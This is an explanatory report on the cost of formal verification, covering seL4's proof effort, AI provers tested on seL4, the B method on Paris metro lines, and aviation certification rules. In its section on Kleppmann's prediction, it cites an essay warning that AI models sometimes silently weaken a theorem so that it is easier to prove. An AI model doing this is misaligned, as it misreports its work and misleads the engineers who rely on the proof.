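# The economics of formal verification, and whether AI changes who verifies what

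## What formal verification is and what makes it expensive

Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked mathematics, that a program or an electronic circuit meets a specification for every input the specification covers. Researchers have built tools for it since the 1960s, and engineers have used them on operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic code, train control systems and processor chips. Most other software has not been formally verified. The usual explanation is that proofs were too expensive, because a proof could take far longer to write than the program itself and few people knew how to write one. AI systems now write such proofs too, and much faster, which reopens the questions of which programs are worth verifying, who should do the work and who would pay for it.

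### A specification, a proof and a checker

Take a function that receives two whole numbers and returns the larger one.

```
max(a, b):
    if a >= b then return a
    else return b
```

A specification is the precise written statement of what the program must do. For this function it needs three clauses: the result is at least a, the result is at least b, and the result equals either a or b. The third clause is the easiest to forget. Without it, a function that added the absolute values of a and b would also meet the specification, because that sum is never smaller than either number. A specification is called vacuous when it is so weak that readers learn little or nothing about the program from a proof against it.

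The proof has two cases, one for each result of the comparison. If a is at least b, the program returns a, which is at least a, at least b, and equal to a. If a is smaller than b, the program returns b, which is larger than a, at least b, and equal to b. One of the two cases always holds, so the three clauses hold for every pair of whole numbers.

A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If a and b are 64-bit numbers, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. That gap hardly matters for a function this simple. For *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced users of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One user said that for most code, a dozen tests reach every interesting path and a proof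 makes the code no more correct. Proofs are worth more when the dangerous input is one nobody thought to test.

Loops make the proof harder. An example from Dafny's developers is a program that finds the whole-number square root of N. It starts with r at 0 and keeps adding 1 as long as the square of r + 1 does not exceed N. The specification requires that r squared be at most N and that the square of r + 1 be greater than N. Dafny can prove this if the programmer supplies one hint, that r squared is at most N every time round the loop, but not without it. The hint is true at the start, when r is 0, and stays true because the program adds 1 only when the next square is at most N. The loop stops when the next square is greater than N, which is the other half of the specification.

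On paper, a reader would have to follow such arguments and could miss a gap. In a proof assistant, a program such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle for writing and checking proofs, a small core called the proof checker accepts or rejects each proof by fixed rules, whether a professor or a language model wrote it. The result still depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean: the checker, the specification, the assumptions and the model of the machine. Errors in the trusted base do occur. One of the Dafny users verified a small routine that then failed an ordinary test, because the tool that translates Dafny into the language the program runs in had a bug.

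### Tools that ask for different amounts of human work

Proof assistants require the most human work. A person breaks the theorem into proof obligations, statements that each need their own proof, and guides the assistant through them. According to Dafny's developers, the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

In Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and SPARK (a subset of Ada), the programmer writes the specification and some hints beside the code, and an automatic solver searches for the proof. This spares the programmer a great deal of detail, except when the solver fails. Mugnier and colleagues reproduce a function that computes a percentage of a price. The solver could not prove that the result was never negative, because it had not derived the fact that two non-negative numbers have a non-negative product, and the error message did not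 mention this. An inexperienced user added a hint about the wrong thing. The solver is also part of the trusted base, since no small checker verifies its results.

Model checking replaces the proof with a search. A tool explores all states of a design, or of a simplified model of it, and looks for a violation. The engineer writes the model and the property to check, and if the tool finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that leads there. However, the number of states grows very quickly with the size of the design, and a clean result for a simplified model does not show that the code matches the model. Static analysis requires the least work. The tool scans the code for fixed kinds of error, such as misuse of memory, and the programmer mostly sorts real alarms from false ones. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis mention in *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice* that Facebook's Infer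 looks for such errors in mobile apps that over a billion people use. Infer works without a specification of what those apps should do, so it cannot check whether they behave as intended.

### The five jobs

The cost of verifying a program comes from five jobs: choosing the target, writing the specification, proving, checking that the specification is the right one, and maintaining the proof. Much of the best evidence on these jobs comes from *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), for which Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people working with proof assistants or solver-based tools and analysed 29 of the interviews.

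The choice of what to verify depends mostly on how much harm a failure would do. Of the 29, 22 named the software's criticality as a key criterion. Eleven said that verification works only where the requirements are well defined. Brugger and colleagues advise managers to verify the critical components and use testing and lighter tools for the rest. This adds work, because a verified component relies on assumptions about the unverified code around it, and somebody has to make sure those assumptions hold.

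Writing the specification means expressing someone's intention in logic. One interviewee called this the bottleneck, and Brugger and colleagues were surprised to find that in some projects it delayed people more than the proofs did. Two Dafny users in the study by Mugnier and colleagues, both working on cryptography, first write their requirements in English, with fixed keywords such as MUST and MAY. They then attach each requirement to the code it governs and translate it into a formal clause. They think highly of the method, but it gives them another layer to keep up to date.

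Formal verification's reputation for difficulty comes mainly from proving. Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira surveyed 31 users of Dafny, Frama-C and similar tools for *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025), and 64.5% had trouble designing a proof strategy that the tool would accept. People with more than three years' experience did not differ significantly from less experienced users, but the groups had only 13 and 18 people, so the survey could have detected only a large difference.

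A proof checker cannot do the fourth job, because it can only check a program against the specification people gave it. For example, the percentage function's specification guaranteed only that the result would not be negative, so a function that always returned zero would have passed. The specification also required a percentage of at most 100, but the proof never used that condition. An experienced reviewer takes an unused condition as a sign that the guarantee is too weak. Other teams test the specification against how real systems behave. One team tested its verified program extensively with generated inputs, then ran it beside the production system for months and still found seven or eight differences.

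A working proof may fail after a small edit to the code, and with solver-based tools it may also fail after a solver update or on a different computer. One Dafny user reported spending a month on restructuring to stabilize such proofs. In the interviews by Brugger and colleagues, 12 of 29 people raised proof maintenance, and the general advice was to verify code that has stopped changing. This conflicts with their other advice, to start verifying early.

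An older survey, Gleirscher and Marmsoler's *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018, later extended), seems to contradict them. Its 216 respondents rated a list of obstacles, and maintainability was the least difficult. But they used every family of tools, and someone who uses a model checker can often just run it again. Among practitioners, users of theorem proving were one of the two groups that most often called maintenance tough, so the fifth job seems to fall mainly on people who have proofs to maintain.

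### When it pays

Verification is worth paying for when the five jobs cost less than the loss the payer avoids. This loss includes only failures that the specification rules out and that cheaper methods would have missed. It also excludes losses that fall on others, so a firm deciding on financial grounds will give little weight to a defect that ruins its customers but costs the firm almost nothing. Verification can therefore become worthwhile either because the jobs get cheaper or because someone makes the payer bear more of the loss.

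### What practitioners say about use

None of the surveys measures the share of all developers who use formal methods (the wider name for all these techniques), because they recruit through specialist mailing lists and personal contacts, which tend to reach specialists. Half of the respondents whom Gleirscher and Marmsoler reached between August 2017 and March 2019 had used formal methods in practice, as engineers or consultants. By their own estimate, the sample covers at most 0.1% of the people who work on critical software. The survey is more useful for understanding why people use formal methods. Private interest motivated respondents much more than regulators did. Scalability and a lack of skills ranked as the top obstacles.

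The *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, which predates 2020, covered 31 people at nine organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the US aviation regulator. Eighteen said their organisation's use of formal methods had grown over the previous five years, and two said it had shrunk. The main barriers to adoption were education, tools and the industrial environment (contracts, schedules, staff changes).

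Experts disagree about how widely formal methods are used. Bowen (2025), in slides for the British Computer Society, describes them as "still little used in practice" outside safety and security. *Formal Methods in Industry*, a paper with many academic contributors, calls them "widely applied in industry". Much of this disagreement is about what the term means. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) found at least four meanings among its 130 respondents, who were career specialists in the subject. A lightweight definition includes type checking, which most programmers use daily, while a heavyweight one counts only full mathematical proof, which has had only isolated successes. The respondents also disagreed about whether formal methods are necessary. When polled in June 2020, 62% thought that designing trustworthy systems without them was probably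 or definitely impossible, and the other 38% thought it was possible.

People often give expertise and money as reasons for not using formal verification. In the interviews by Brugger and colleagues, 19 of 29 people said that the work takes a lot of expertise, and 10 brought up cost against benefit. One called verification "ridiculously expensive". More than half of the interviewees build verification tools themselves, so this was not a group hostile to verification. On the buyer's side, engineers at the defence company BAE Systems report the same steep learning curve in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, Chiari (2025) found that Dezyne, a commercial tool whose users include Philips, did not disrupt existing ways of working.

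### Kleppmann's prediction

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* (8 December 2025) that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream of software engineering. This report tests his forecast against ten cases, from the seL4 kernel, whose proof took about 20 person-years, to the AI-written proofs of 2026.

Kleppmann gives three reasons. First, verification is about to become vastly cheaper because language models are learning to write proofs. Second, AI-generated code needs verification because people would otherwise have to review all of it by hand. Third, the precision of proof makes up for the unreliability of language models, because the checker will reject any nonsense a model invents and the model can try again.

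Evidence for Kleppmann's first reason soon appeared in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of the CertiRocq compiler. In February 2026, an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line proof in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. The developer wrote no proof code, but pointed the agent to the next proof obligation and explained the reasoning when it got stuck. The essay also warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. The checker would accept the weaker theorem, so Kleppmann's third reason applies to proofs but not to specifications. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification and regards this as progress, because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof.

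The second reason establishes a need for verification, but not a willingness to pay for it. In an October 2025 survey of over 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96% said they do not fully trust AI-generated code, yet only 48% said they always check it before committing it to the shared codebase. These checks are reviews and tests, which take far less effort than writing a specification. Developers who skip them are unlikely to pay for proofs unless the proofs require almost no work from them.

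Kleppmann also gives the strongest reason for doubt. He notes that bugs are partly a negative externality, a cost that falls on users rather than on the developer who could have prevented it. Cheaper proofs don't increase the developer's own losses from bugs, so a developer who loses almost nothing will still find the remaining verification work too expensive.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* (1979) that verification would be hard to justify and manage because real programs keep changing and their specifications are complex. They meant this objection to apply to proofs "no matter how obtained", so an AI system that only writes proofs would not answer it. The system would also have to repair the proofs after every change and help people work out what they wanted the program to do.

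## The seL4 operating-system kernel: what a proof cost before AI

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. A bug there can damage anything else on the machine. For that reason researchers at NICTA, a research centre that the Australian government funded, chose a kernel as the first component to verify. They finished the main proof in July 2009. They wrote it by hand and published what it cost, and people still quote their numbers as the price of a proof.

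seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers kept it small by moving everything they could, including device drivers, into ordinary programs. About 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code remained in the kernel. This code manages memory, passes messages between programs, decides which program runs next and controls access. A program can use a piece of memory or a message channel only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and grants rights over it.

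### What the team proved and what it assumed

The main theorem is that the C code never does anything its specification does not allow, a property called functional correctness. The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel, which the team's 2010 article *seL4* illustrates with the scheduler, the part that chooses the next program to run. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready. The executable specification, which a tool translated from a Haskell prototype, requires that higher-priority programs go first and that programs of equal priority take turns. The C code implements the same rule with pointers and linked lists. The team used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code follows the executable specification and that the executable specification follows the abstract one. This meant showing that every step possible in the more detailed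 description has a corresponding step in the more abstract one that leads to a matching state.

The 2009 proof of seL4 covered 7,500 lines of C and assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. If those assumptions hold, nobody can crash the kernel with a malformed request, overflow its buffers or make it run foreign code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the team's later proofs of integrity (no program can change data without permission) and confidentiality (no program can learn data without permission). Binary-level verification then removed the need to trust the compiler, but the assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware still had to be trusted. The model of the machine has no clock, so the confidentiality proof does not rule out leaks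 through the time an operation takes.

Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof found another 144. Most were typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the code checked whether an interrupt was waiting by comparing a value with zero, but the hardware signals "no interrupt" with 255. The earlier proof step, which connected the two specifications, led to about 500 changes in them. Roughly half corrected design mistakes, and the rest made the proof easier. The team therefore got much of the specification right only by trying to prove things about it.

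### How many person-years

Klein and colleagues break down the work up to the first complete proof as follows. Most of these figures are rough estimates, which they call conservative.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design and documentation | 2.0 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| The two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification follows the abstract one | 8 |
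| Proof that the C code follows the executable specification | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Other publications give different totals, mainly because they count different things. The often-quoted 20 person-years cover the proof work in the table, including tools. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (2010) gives 25, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. About 12 of the 25 went into verifying the kernel, close to the 11.5 the table gives for specifications and proofs. Slides from NICTA (2009) split the same 25 into 12 for the kernel proof, 10 for general frameworks and most of the rest for design. Toby Murray (2015), a member of the team, told the project's mailing list to treat the 2014 figures as authoritative.

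Assuming 220 working days a year, the proof took about half a person-day per line of C, or 0.3 excluding work on general tools. Writing the kernel took less than half an hour per line. The team's *Proof Statistics* page puts the proof at 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 23 for each line of C in the kernel, or 27 for each line the proof covers.

The effort of building the tools counts toward the first verified kernel but not toward a second project, which could reuse them. Klein and colleagues expected a similar new kernel to need 8 person-years in all, 6 of them for the proof.

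### Dollars per line, and two comparisons

The 2014 account converts the 22.7 person-years into $362 per line of code, which implies about $139,000 per person-year. Klein's 2010 paper gives a similar figure, under $350 per line, but it covers only the 12 person-years on the kernel. For all 25 person-years he gives $700 per line, which implies more than $240,000 per person-year, so the two similar figures don't confirm each other. A 2016 blog post from the team, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, rounds the cost to "less than $400" and adds that this leaves out one-off investments in tools, although the $362 in the 2014 account includes them.

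The blog post compares seL4 with Pistachio, an unverified microkernel that a university team in Karlsruhe built in about 6 person-years, and finds that seL4 cost only two to three times as much. That ratio counts 13.7 person-years for seL4, which excludes work on the tools; including it raises the ratio to nearly four. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017), by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, instead puts verification at about five times the cost of ordinary good-quality engineering of embedded software. The blog post points out that Pistachio's figure leaves out years of later bug-hunting. But seL4's figure also leaves out the work of maintaining the proof.

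The second comparison is more favorable to seL4. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, with levels up to EAL7. The team cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6. The blog post traces a figure of this size to Green Hills, a company that estimated the full cost of its own high-assurance kernel around 2006, including design, implementation, validation, evaluation and certification. seL4's $362 per line covers neither evaluation nor certification. Klein called the comparison "not entirely fair", because Common Criteria is mostly about security properties rather than functional correctness and because verification is only one part of certification. But he argued that verification is the most expensive part, and that a proof about the code gives more assurance than EAL6 or even EAL7, which requires no formal link between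 the design and the code.

Everyone who makes these comparisons has a stake in them. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) go furthest in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, claiming that affordability "is no longer a barrier to security". Three of the six worked for General Dynamics, which planned to use seL4 in its products, and the other three belonged to the seL4 team. Even if they are right about EAL6, the comparison applies only to buyers who already pay about $1,000 per line. Klein himself concluded that, for everyone else, the method "does not lend itself to casual software development".

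### Can anyone predict the effort?

The seL4 team went back through its records to look for ways a manager could have estimated the cost of a proof before work started. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* reports three relationships. The specification of each kernel call grows in proportion to its C code, and the person-weeks a proof takes grow in proportion to its length in lines. But the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves, measured by the number of distinct definitions involved, so a statement twice as large needs a proof about four times as long.

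One likely reason is the kernel's invariants, facts that must hold at all times, such as that a certain list of programs contains no broken links. Someone has to prove that the code that edits the list preserves this fact and that no other part of the kernel can break it, so each new invariant adds work throughout the kernel. Proving the invariants took 80% of the effort in the first and larger step of the proof.

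If the square law held for whole systems, verifying two independent halves would take half as much effort as verifying one interdependent whole. This would favour small, separate components, and a microkernel would be among the worst cases because its parts depend heavily on one another. The team saw a hint of the possible saving in effort when it wrote a file system in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the code is correct. The effort fell from 1.4 person-years per thousand lines to 0.6, though the team had verified only two functions, about 500 lines in all.

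The square law cannot yet reliably predict what a proof will cost. It fits well only after excluding definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses, and nobody knows exactly which those are before the proof is written. The multiplier also varies widely between projects. In a wider study of an archive of Isabelle proofs, the relationship held for only about 50 of some 200 entries, although proofs about software fitted best.

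### What changes cost, and who pays for them

seL4's proofs have been kept up to date as the kernel has changed, despite the objection by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that real programs keep changing. The proofs had passed 600,000 lines by 2017. The effort of re-proving after a change depends less on the change's size than on the invariants it disturbs. The article *seL4* describes a new call, combining several existing ones, that took a day to design and write and less than a person-week to re-prove. A different change, to the way programs reply to messages, affected less than 5% of the code but broke basic assumptions about capabilities, and re-proving took about a person-year. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to add and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. According to Klein and colleagues, a later redesign of the scheduler took nine person-months of proof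 work. The verified code no longer needed bug fixes, which removed one common reason for changing it.

These costs make the team selective about what it verifies. In 2014 the verified code for passing a message took 227 processor cycles, while the fastest unverified version took 188. The team saw no technical obstacle to verifying the faster version but had not judged it worth the work. Larger features can go unverified for years. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* listed real-time scheduling among the kernel's recent additions in 2017. Proofcraft, a company run by former NICTA researchers, completed the functional correctness proof of the configuration for mixed-criticality real-time systems, in which safety-critical and less critical programs share a processor, as they may in a car, in June 2026. The proof so far covers only RISC-V processors (Proofcraft, 2026).

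Each processor family needs its own proofs. For 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft finished proving functional correctness in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is paying to extend the real-time proof to the same processors. Germany's Cyberagentur funds work on a version that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each processor core. Gerwin Klein (2015) told the mailing list that anyone who wants a verified feature or port not already on the agenda has to bring enough money to make it worthwhile. He also called predicting the cost of a re-proof "a bit of a black art".

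Most of this money comes from governments that worry about attacks on their own systems and would bear much of the loss if one succeeded. The uses of seL4 fit that pattern, and by 2017 it had run in space, in autonomous aircraft and in connected devices. The best-documented case is Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot and that made successful test flights with seL4 in a DARPA programme. Professional attackers started with full control of a Linux system on board but could not reach the critical functions from there. The same attackers had succeeded against earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. The more than two billion devices that General Dynamics advertised ran earlier kernels from the same line of research, not seL4.

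### AI systems on seL4's proofs

In 2026 several research groups used seL4's public proofs to test AI provers. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model small enough to run on a company's own machines. Given a theorem with the relevant definitions and earlier results, it writes the whole proof in one go. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. The previous best was 27.06%, by GPT-4, but on a different set of 340 theorems, so the gap only roughly measures the improvement. *PROMISE* (2026), also evaluated on seL4, looks up existing proofs and uses them to build new ones step by step.

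He, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* that their system cuts the human effort of writing proofs by 71.1%. They trained small language models on about 26,000 theorems from seL4 and tested the system on about 2,800 others. At each point in a proof, the model suggests 128 possible next steps. Isabelle tries them, a repair routine fixes some of those that fail, and other tools discard any step that leads to a false statement. The system then continues from the most promising partial proofs. If the search gets stuck, Isabelle's automatic prover makes a last attempt.

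With the better of two models, the system proved 77.6% of the test theorems without human help, compared with 40.3% for the automatic prover alone. It also proved 69.8% of theorems from parts of seL4 absent from the training data, so it was not just repeating proofs it had seen. But it did best on short proofs. Its success rate on proofs longer than ten lines was about 20%, and the theorems it solved account for only 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test.

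The 71.1% comes from a simulation. For each theorem, He and colleagues gave the system a growing share of the existing human proof, starting from nothing, until it could finish the rest. They counted the remaining lines as effort saved and averaged over theorems, so a one-line proof counts as much as a fifty-line one. They did not time anyone at work. The opening lines came from finished proofs, whose writers had already discarded their failed attempts. An engineer with a new theorem would have to find those lines first, and would not know at what point the system could take over. The engineer may also have to wait, because successful proofs took 139 minutes on average, though more than half took under ten.

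Another problem with the number is that the paper's formula multiplies each group of theorems by the share of the proof that the system was given, so a fully automatic proof would count as no saving. If the formula used the share that the system wrote instead, the average would be at least 77.6%, the proportion of theorems that needed no help, unless this experiment used the weaker model or a harder set of theorems.

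Even a correct average would cover only part of the job. Every test theorem was already stated, nearly all were known to be provable, and the earlier results they relied on were in place. The original team also had to think of the invariants and correct the specifications. If an AI system had done all the proving in the table, the kernel and its specifications would still have taken 2.7 of the 13.7 person-years spent on everything except the tools. This would have saved about 80% of the effort, assuming people would have found the same design mistakes without working on the proofs.

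These results are also weak evidence of what the strongest AI systems of late 2026 can do. He and colleagues chose small models because they are cheap to run many thousands of times. They gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro only one example theorem, and both failed to prove it after about a minute of reasoning and several rounds of corrections. He and colleagues suggest that a stronger model, working as an agent that runs Isabelle itself and plans the long proofs, might replace parts of their system. Two researchers have since used roughly this approach on another small kernel, xv6, and finished in 102 days.

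## Trains and aircraft: proofs in certified software

RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, turned to formal verification because it feared accidents, whereas governments paid for most of seL4's proofs because they feared attacks on their own systems. In the 1980s RATP and its suppliers were building SACEM, which automatically brakes speeding suburban trains, and they asked the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial to help validate it. SACEM was the first safety-critical control software on French railways. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Abrial's approach, an early sketch of what became the B method, uncovered major safety problems that other checks had missed. According to slides from Atelier B (2001), the team found about 20 design and coding errors, and service began a year late.

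SACEM also meant that Paris didn't need another railway line, which saved hundreds of millions of dollars, according to ter Beek and colleagues. RATP, the French railways and a transport research institute spent far less, €3 million over five years, to turn a prototype proof tool into an industrial one, according to Atelier B's *The big picture* (2021). RATP then asked for the B method on Line 14, its first driverless metro line. The tool, called Atelier B, now belongs to the French engineering company CLEARSY.

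### How the B method works

In the B method, engineers write the program and its proof together. They start from a short mathematical description and add detail until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. The shuttle at Roissy, the airport north of Paris, offers a small example. Its trackside computers must know which sections of track, called blocks, are occupied. In simplified form, the engineers describe this twice:

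```
abstract model:  occupied := occupied ∪ {blocks with a triggered detector}

concrete model:  for each block b:
                     if a detector of b is triggered then table[b] := TRUE

link:            occupied = {b such that table[b] = TRUE}
```

The abstract model treats the occupied blocks as a mathematical set, and the operation adds every block with a triggered detector. Engineers also state, as a safety property, that a block with a triggered detector is always in the set. They write the model and the property from requirements in ordinary language, which filled about 230 pages at Roissy, and colleagues review the model against those requirements.

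In the next step, called refinement, the engineers replace the set with a table that a small computer can store and the union with a loop. The table has one true-or-false entry per block. The engineers also write down how the two versions correspond. Larger programs go through several refinements.

Atelier B generates the proof obligations from these texts. One is that the safety property holds after the abstract operation, which is true because the operation adds exactly the blocks in question. Another is that if the table matches the set before the operation, it also matches afterwards. Proving this requires the fact that all entries the loop has visited so far are correct. Automatic provers prove most obligations, and a person guides the tool through the rest.

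When the model is concrete enough, a translator turns it into Ada code, and nobody edits the result. Roissy used two separate translators, along with a run-time technique called Digisafe that lets a single processor run safety-critical code. The builders say the process suits only logical, step-by-step software without floating-point arithmetic. On these trains, only the safety-critical third of the software went through it.

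### Line 14 and the Roissy shuttle

Line 14 opened in October 1998 and the Roissy shuttle in April 2007. The same manufacturer, now part of Siemens, built both control systems, so they allow a rare before-and-after comparison. Abrial's *Formal Methods* gives the figures.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Ada generated from B | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
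| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share needing manual proof | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Manual proof, person-months | 7.1 | 4.6 |

Abrial calculated the person-months rather than recording them, assuming that one person completes 15 manual proofs a day and works 21 days a month, so the last row adds no information to the two rows above it. His figures show about 1.8 times the code for two-thirds of the proving time, a smaller gain than his description of roughly twice the code for half the time. Manual proof per line of Ada still fell by about 65%.

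The builders' own slides, Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021), help explain the improvement. Siemens had written tools that carry out refinements by fixed rules, such as "replace a set with a table", and these tools produced 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B. The builders accepted code that ran about 10% less efficiently because it was much cheaper to develop. Models that follow the same rules tend to produce similar proof obligations, so the engineers used 61 reusable proofs to settle about 2,000 of them. The slides list these as automatic. People wrote 745 individual proofs for the remaining 1,400 or so obligations.

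The engineers also added 290 inference rules to the prover. These rules belong to the trusted base, because a false rule would let the prover accept a false statement. Another prover confirmed 243 of them, and people had to validate 20 entirely by hand.

Other sources give different numbers. CLEARSY wrote the Roissy software for Siemens, and its *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* reports 256,653 lines of B, including comments, and 62,056 proofs for one of the shuttle's two control units. For Line 14, *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry* (Leuschel, 2021) reports that 83% of proofs were automatic, while Abrial's figures imply 92%. If Leuschel is right, manual proof on Line 14 took about 15 person-months at Abrial's rate, and the improvement was larger than the table shows.

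Automation was also not always high. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical on-board train protection program with 23,000 proof obligations, 17% of which needed manual proof. By the same arithmetic, that comes to about 12 person-months. The program also needed 3,000 extra proof rules, and people had to prove 15% of those by hand.

Engineers on both projects used proofs instead of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. They also tested the system as a whole. Lecomte and colleagues, who work for CLEARSY, report that nobody found a bug in Line 14's proved software after the proof was complete, either in testing or in more than 20 years of service.

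### The share of the cost that was proof

The Roissy slides also break down the labour. The abstract model took 55% of it, the concrete model took 24%, and the rest went to preparation, management and finishing. Proof made up 29% of the work on the abstract model and 46% on the concrete one, or about 27% of the whole project. Reading the requirements and asking questions about them took another 18%, and inspecting the model took 5%.

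If an AI system had written every proof at Roissy for free, the project would have cost about a quarter less. For seL4, the saving would have been about 80%. Most of the difference comes from the tools used at Roissy, which had already removed most of the manual proving without language models. Even the remaining 27% probably covers more than writing proofs. A proof often fails because the formal model is wrong, and then an engineer has to work out what the system should do. Ten years after the shuttle opened, *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) still described proof, "already mainly automated", as a substantial part of the cost of such projects.

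The requirements caused problems that no prover could have prevented. Siemens adapted the Roissy shuttle's requirements from those of an airport shuttle in Chicago, where less of the control system was computerized and trackside. Abrial reports that this led to several problems, which engineers discovered only when they built the model.

### What better automation did for adoption

B spread mostly within the railway industry even after provers improved, which suggests that expensive proofs were not the main obstacle to wider use. According to Leuschel, about 30% of the world's communication-based train control systems, in which trains report their positions by radio, use B. Most of these are a single product, Alstom's Urbalis 400, which runs on more than 100 metro lines. Siemens also built the software for New York's Canarsie line with the method it had used on Line 14. Ter Beek and colleagues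 report that industrial use of B for software has declined outside the railways, partly because of the expertise required and the cost of exhaustive proof.

In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, who have sold the method for 25 years, companies take up formal methods only if a standard or a customer requires them, or if they make some process about ten times faster. Smartcard makers are their example of companies responding to a standard. Demand there depends on the Common Criteria, which used to require formal methods from level 5+ and later required them only from 6+. RATP and New York's transit authority are examples of customers that require them.

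Data validation is their example of a tenfold gain, and it has little to do with proving programs. A train control program relies on data about the line, such as the positions of signals and the slopes of the track. Engineers used to check about 100,000 items against 1,000 rules by hand, which usually took more than six months, while the data kept changing. Since 2003 they have written the rules in B's mathematical language, and a tool looks for items that break them. Once the rules are written, a check takes minutes. Alstom, Siemens, Thales, General Electric and RATP have all used such tools. A manufacturer can use them without changing how it writes software, whereas developing software in B replaces the whole development process.

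Automating the proofs could not have produced a gain of that size. Proof took 27% of the labour on Roissy, so eliminating that work would have reduced the total labour by a factor of about 1.4. Data validation spread because the tool took over nearly all of a repetitive job.

Cost may not have been the obstacle. Two Siemens engineers wrote after the Canarsie project that B was cheaper than conventional methods over the whole development, from specification to validation. But they had years of experience and ready-made tools, which a newcomer would have to buy or build, and their employer sold the result. There is little independent evidence. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one cost-benefit analysis of formal methods in railways, for a protocol that hands trains over between control centres. It found benefits five times as large as the costs to the infrastructure managers, but the largest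 benefit was time saved for passengers, which would earn a manufacturer money only if its customer paid for it.

The same history gives another reason for slow adoption, based only on its authors' personal experience. When large manufacturers bought small ones, they imposed a single development process and sometimes dropped the formal methods the small ones had used. All of these companies were already building safe trains, so the buyers had no obvious reason to keep the less familiar method.

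### What aircraft regulators require

Aircraft makers had an equally strong interest in safety, but DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software in the United States and Europe, developed around testing. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives.

Under these objectives, developers write high-level requirements and break them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For a line of code that acts only if X and Y are both true, that takes three tests: both true, only X true, and only Y true.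 A flight-control program contains thousands of such decisions, and verification accounts for more than half the cost of avionics software.

Wiels, in *Formal Methods in Aerospace*, describes certification as a negotiation with the authorities (the FAA in the United States and EASA in Europe) that runs throughout development and is separate for each aircraft. Under the previous version of the standard, a company that wanted to use proofs had to argue for them as an alternative method. Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe an effort to make formal methods a recognized approach with its own guidance. The membership list in HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) includes people from the FAA, EASA, Airbus and Dassault, so regulators and likely users wrote the rules together.

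The result was DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C. It lets a company prove, rather than test, that code meets its low-level requirements. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, and the company must justify every assumption.

A company that gives up unit tests also gives up the coverage measurements, which reveal code that no requirement calls for. In their place, DO-333 requires the company to show that it has verified each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or unused code. According to a Military Embedded Systems article on the Ada subset SPARK, a mix of formal verification and reviews can meet these objectives, as Airbus and Dassault have shown.

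A proof about source code does not cover mistakes the compiler makes in translating it. Military Embedded Systems describes one solution. The developer compiles the specification into the program as run-time checks and runs the integration tests, which exercise the assembled software. If the compiler has broken a proved property, a check will very probably fail. The developer then repeats the tests without the checks and confirms that the outputs are the same. Some tests must be run on the flight computer in any case.

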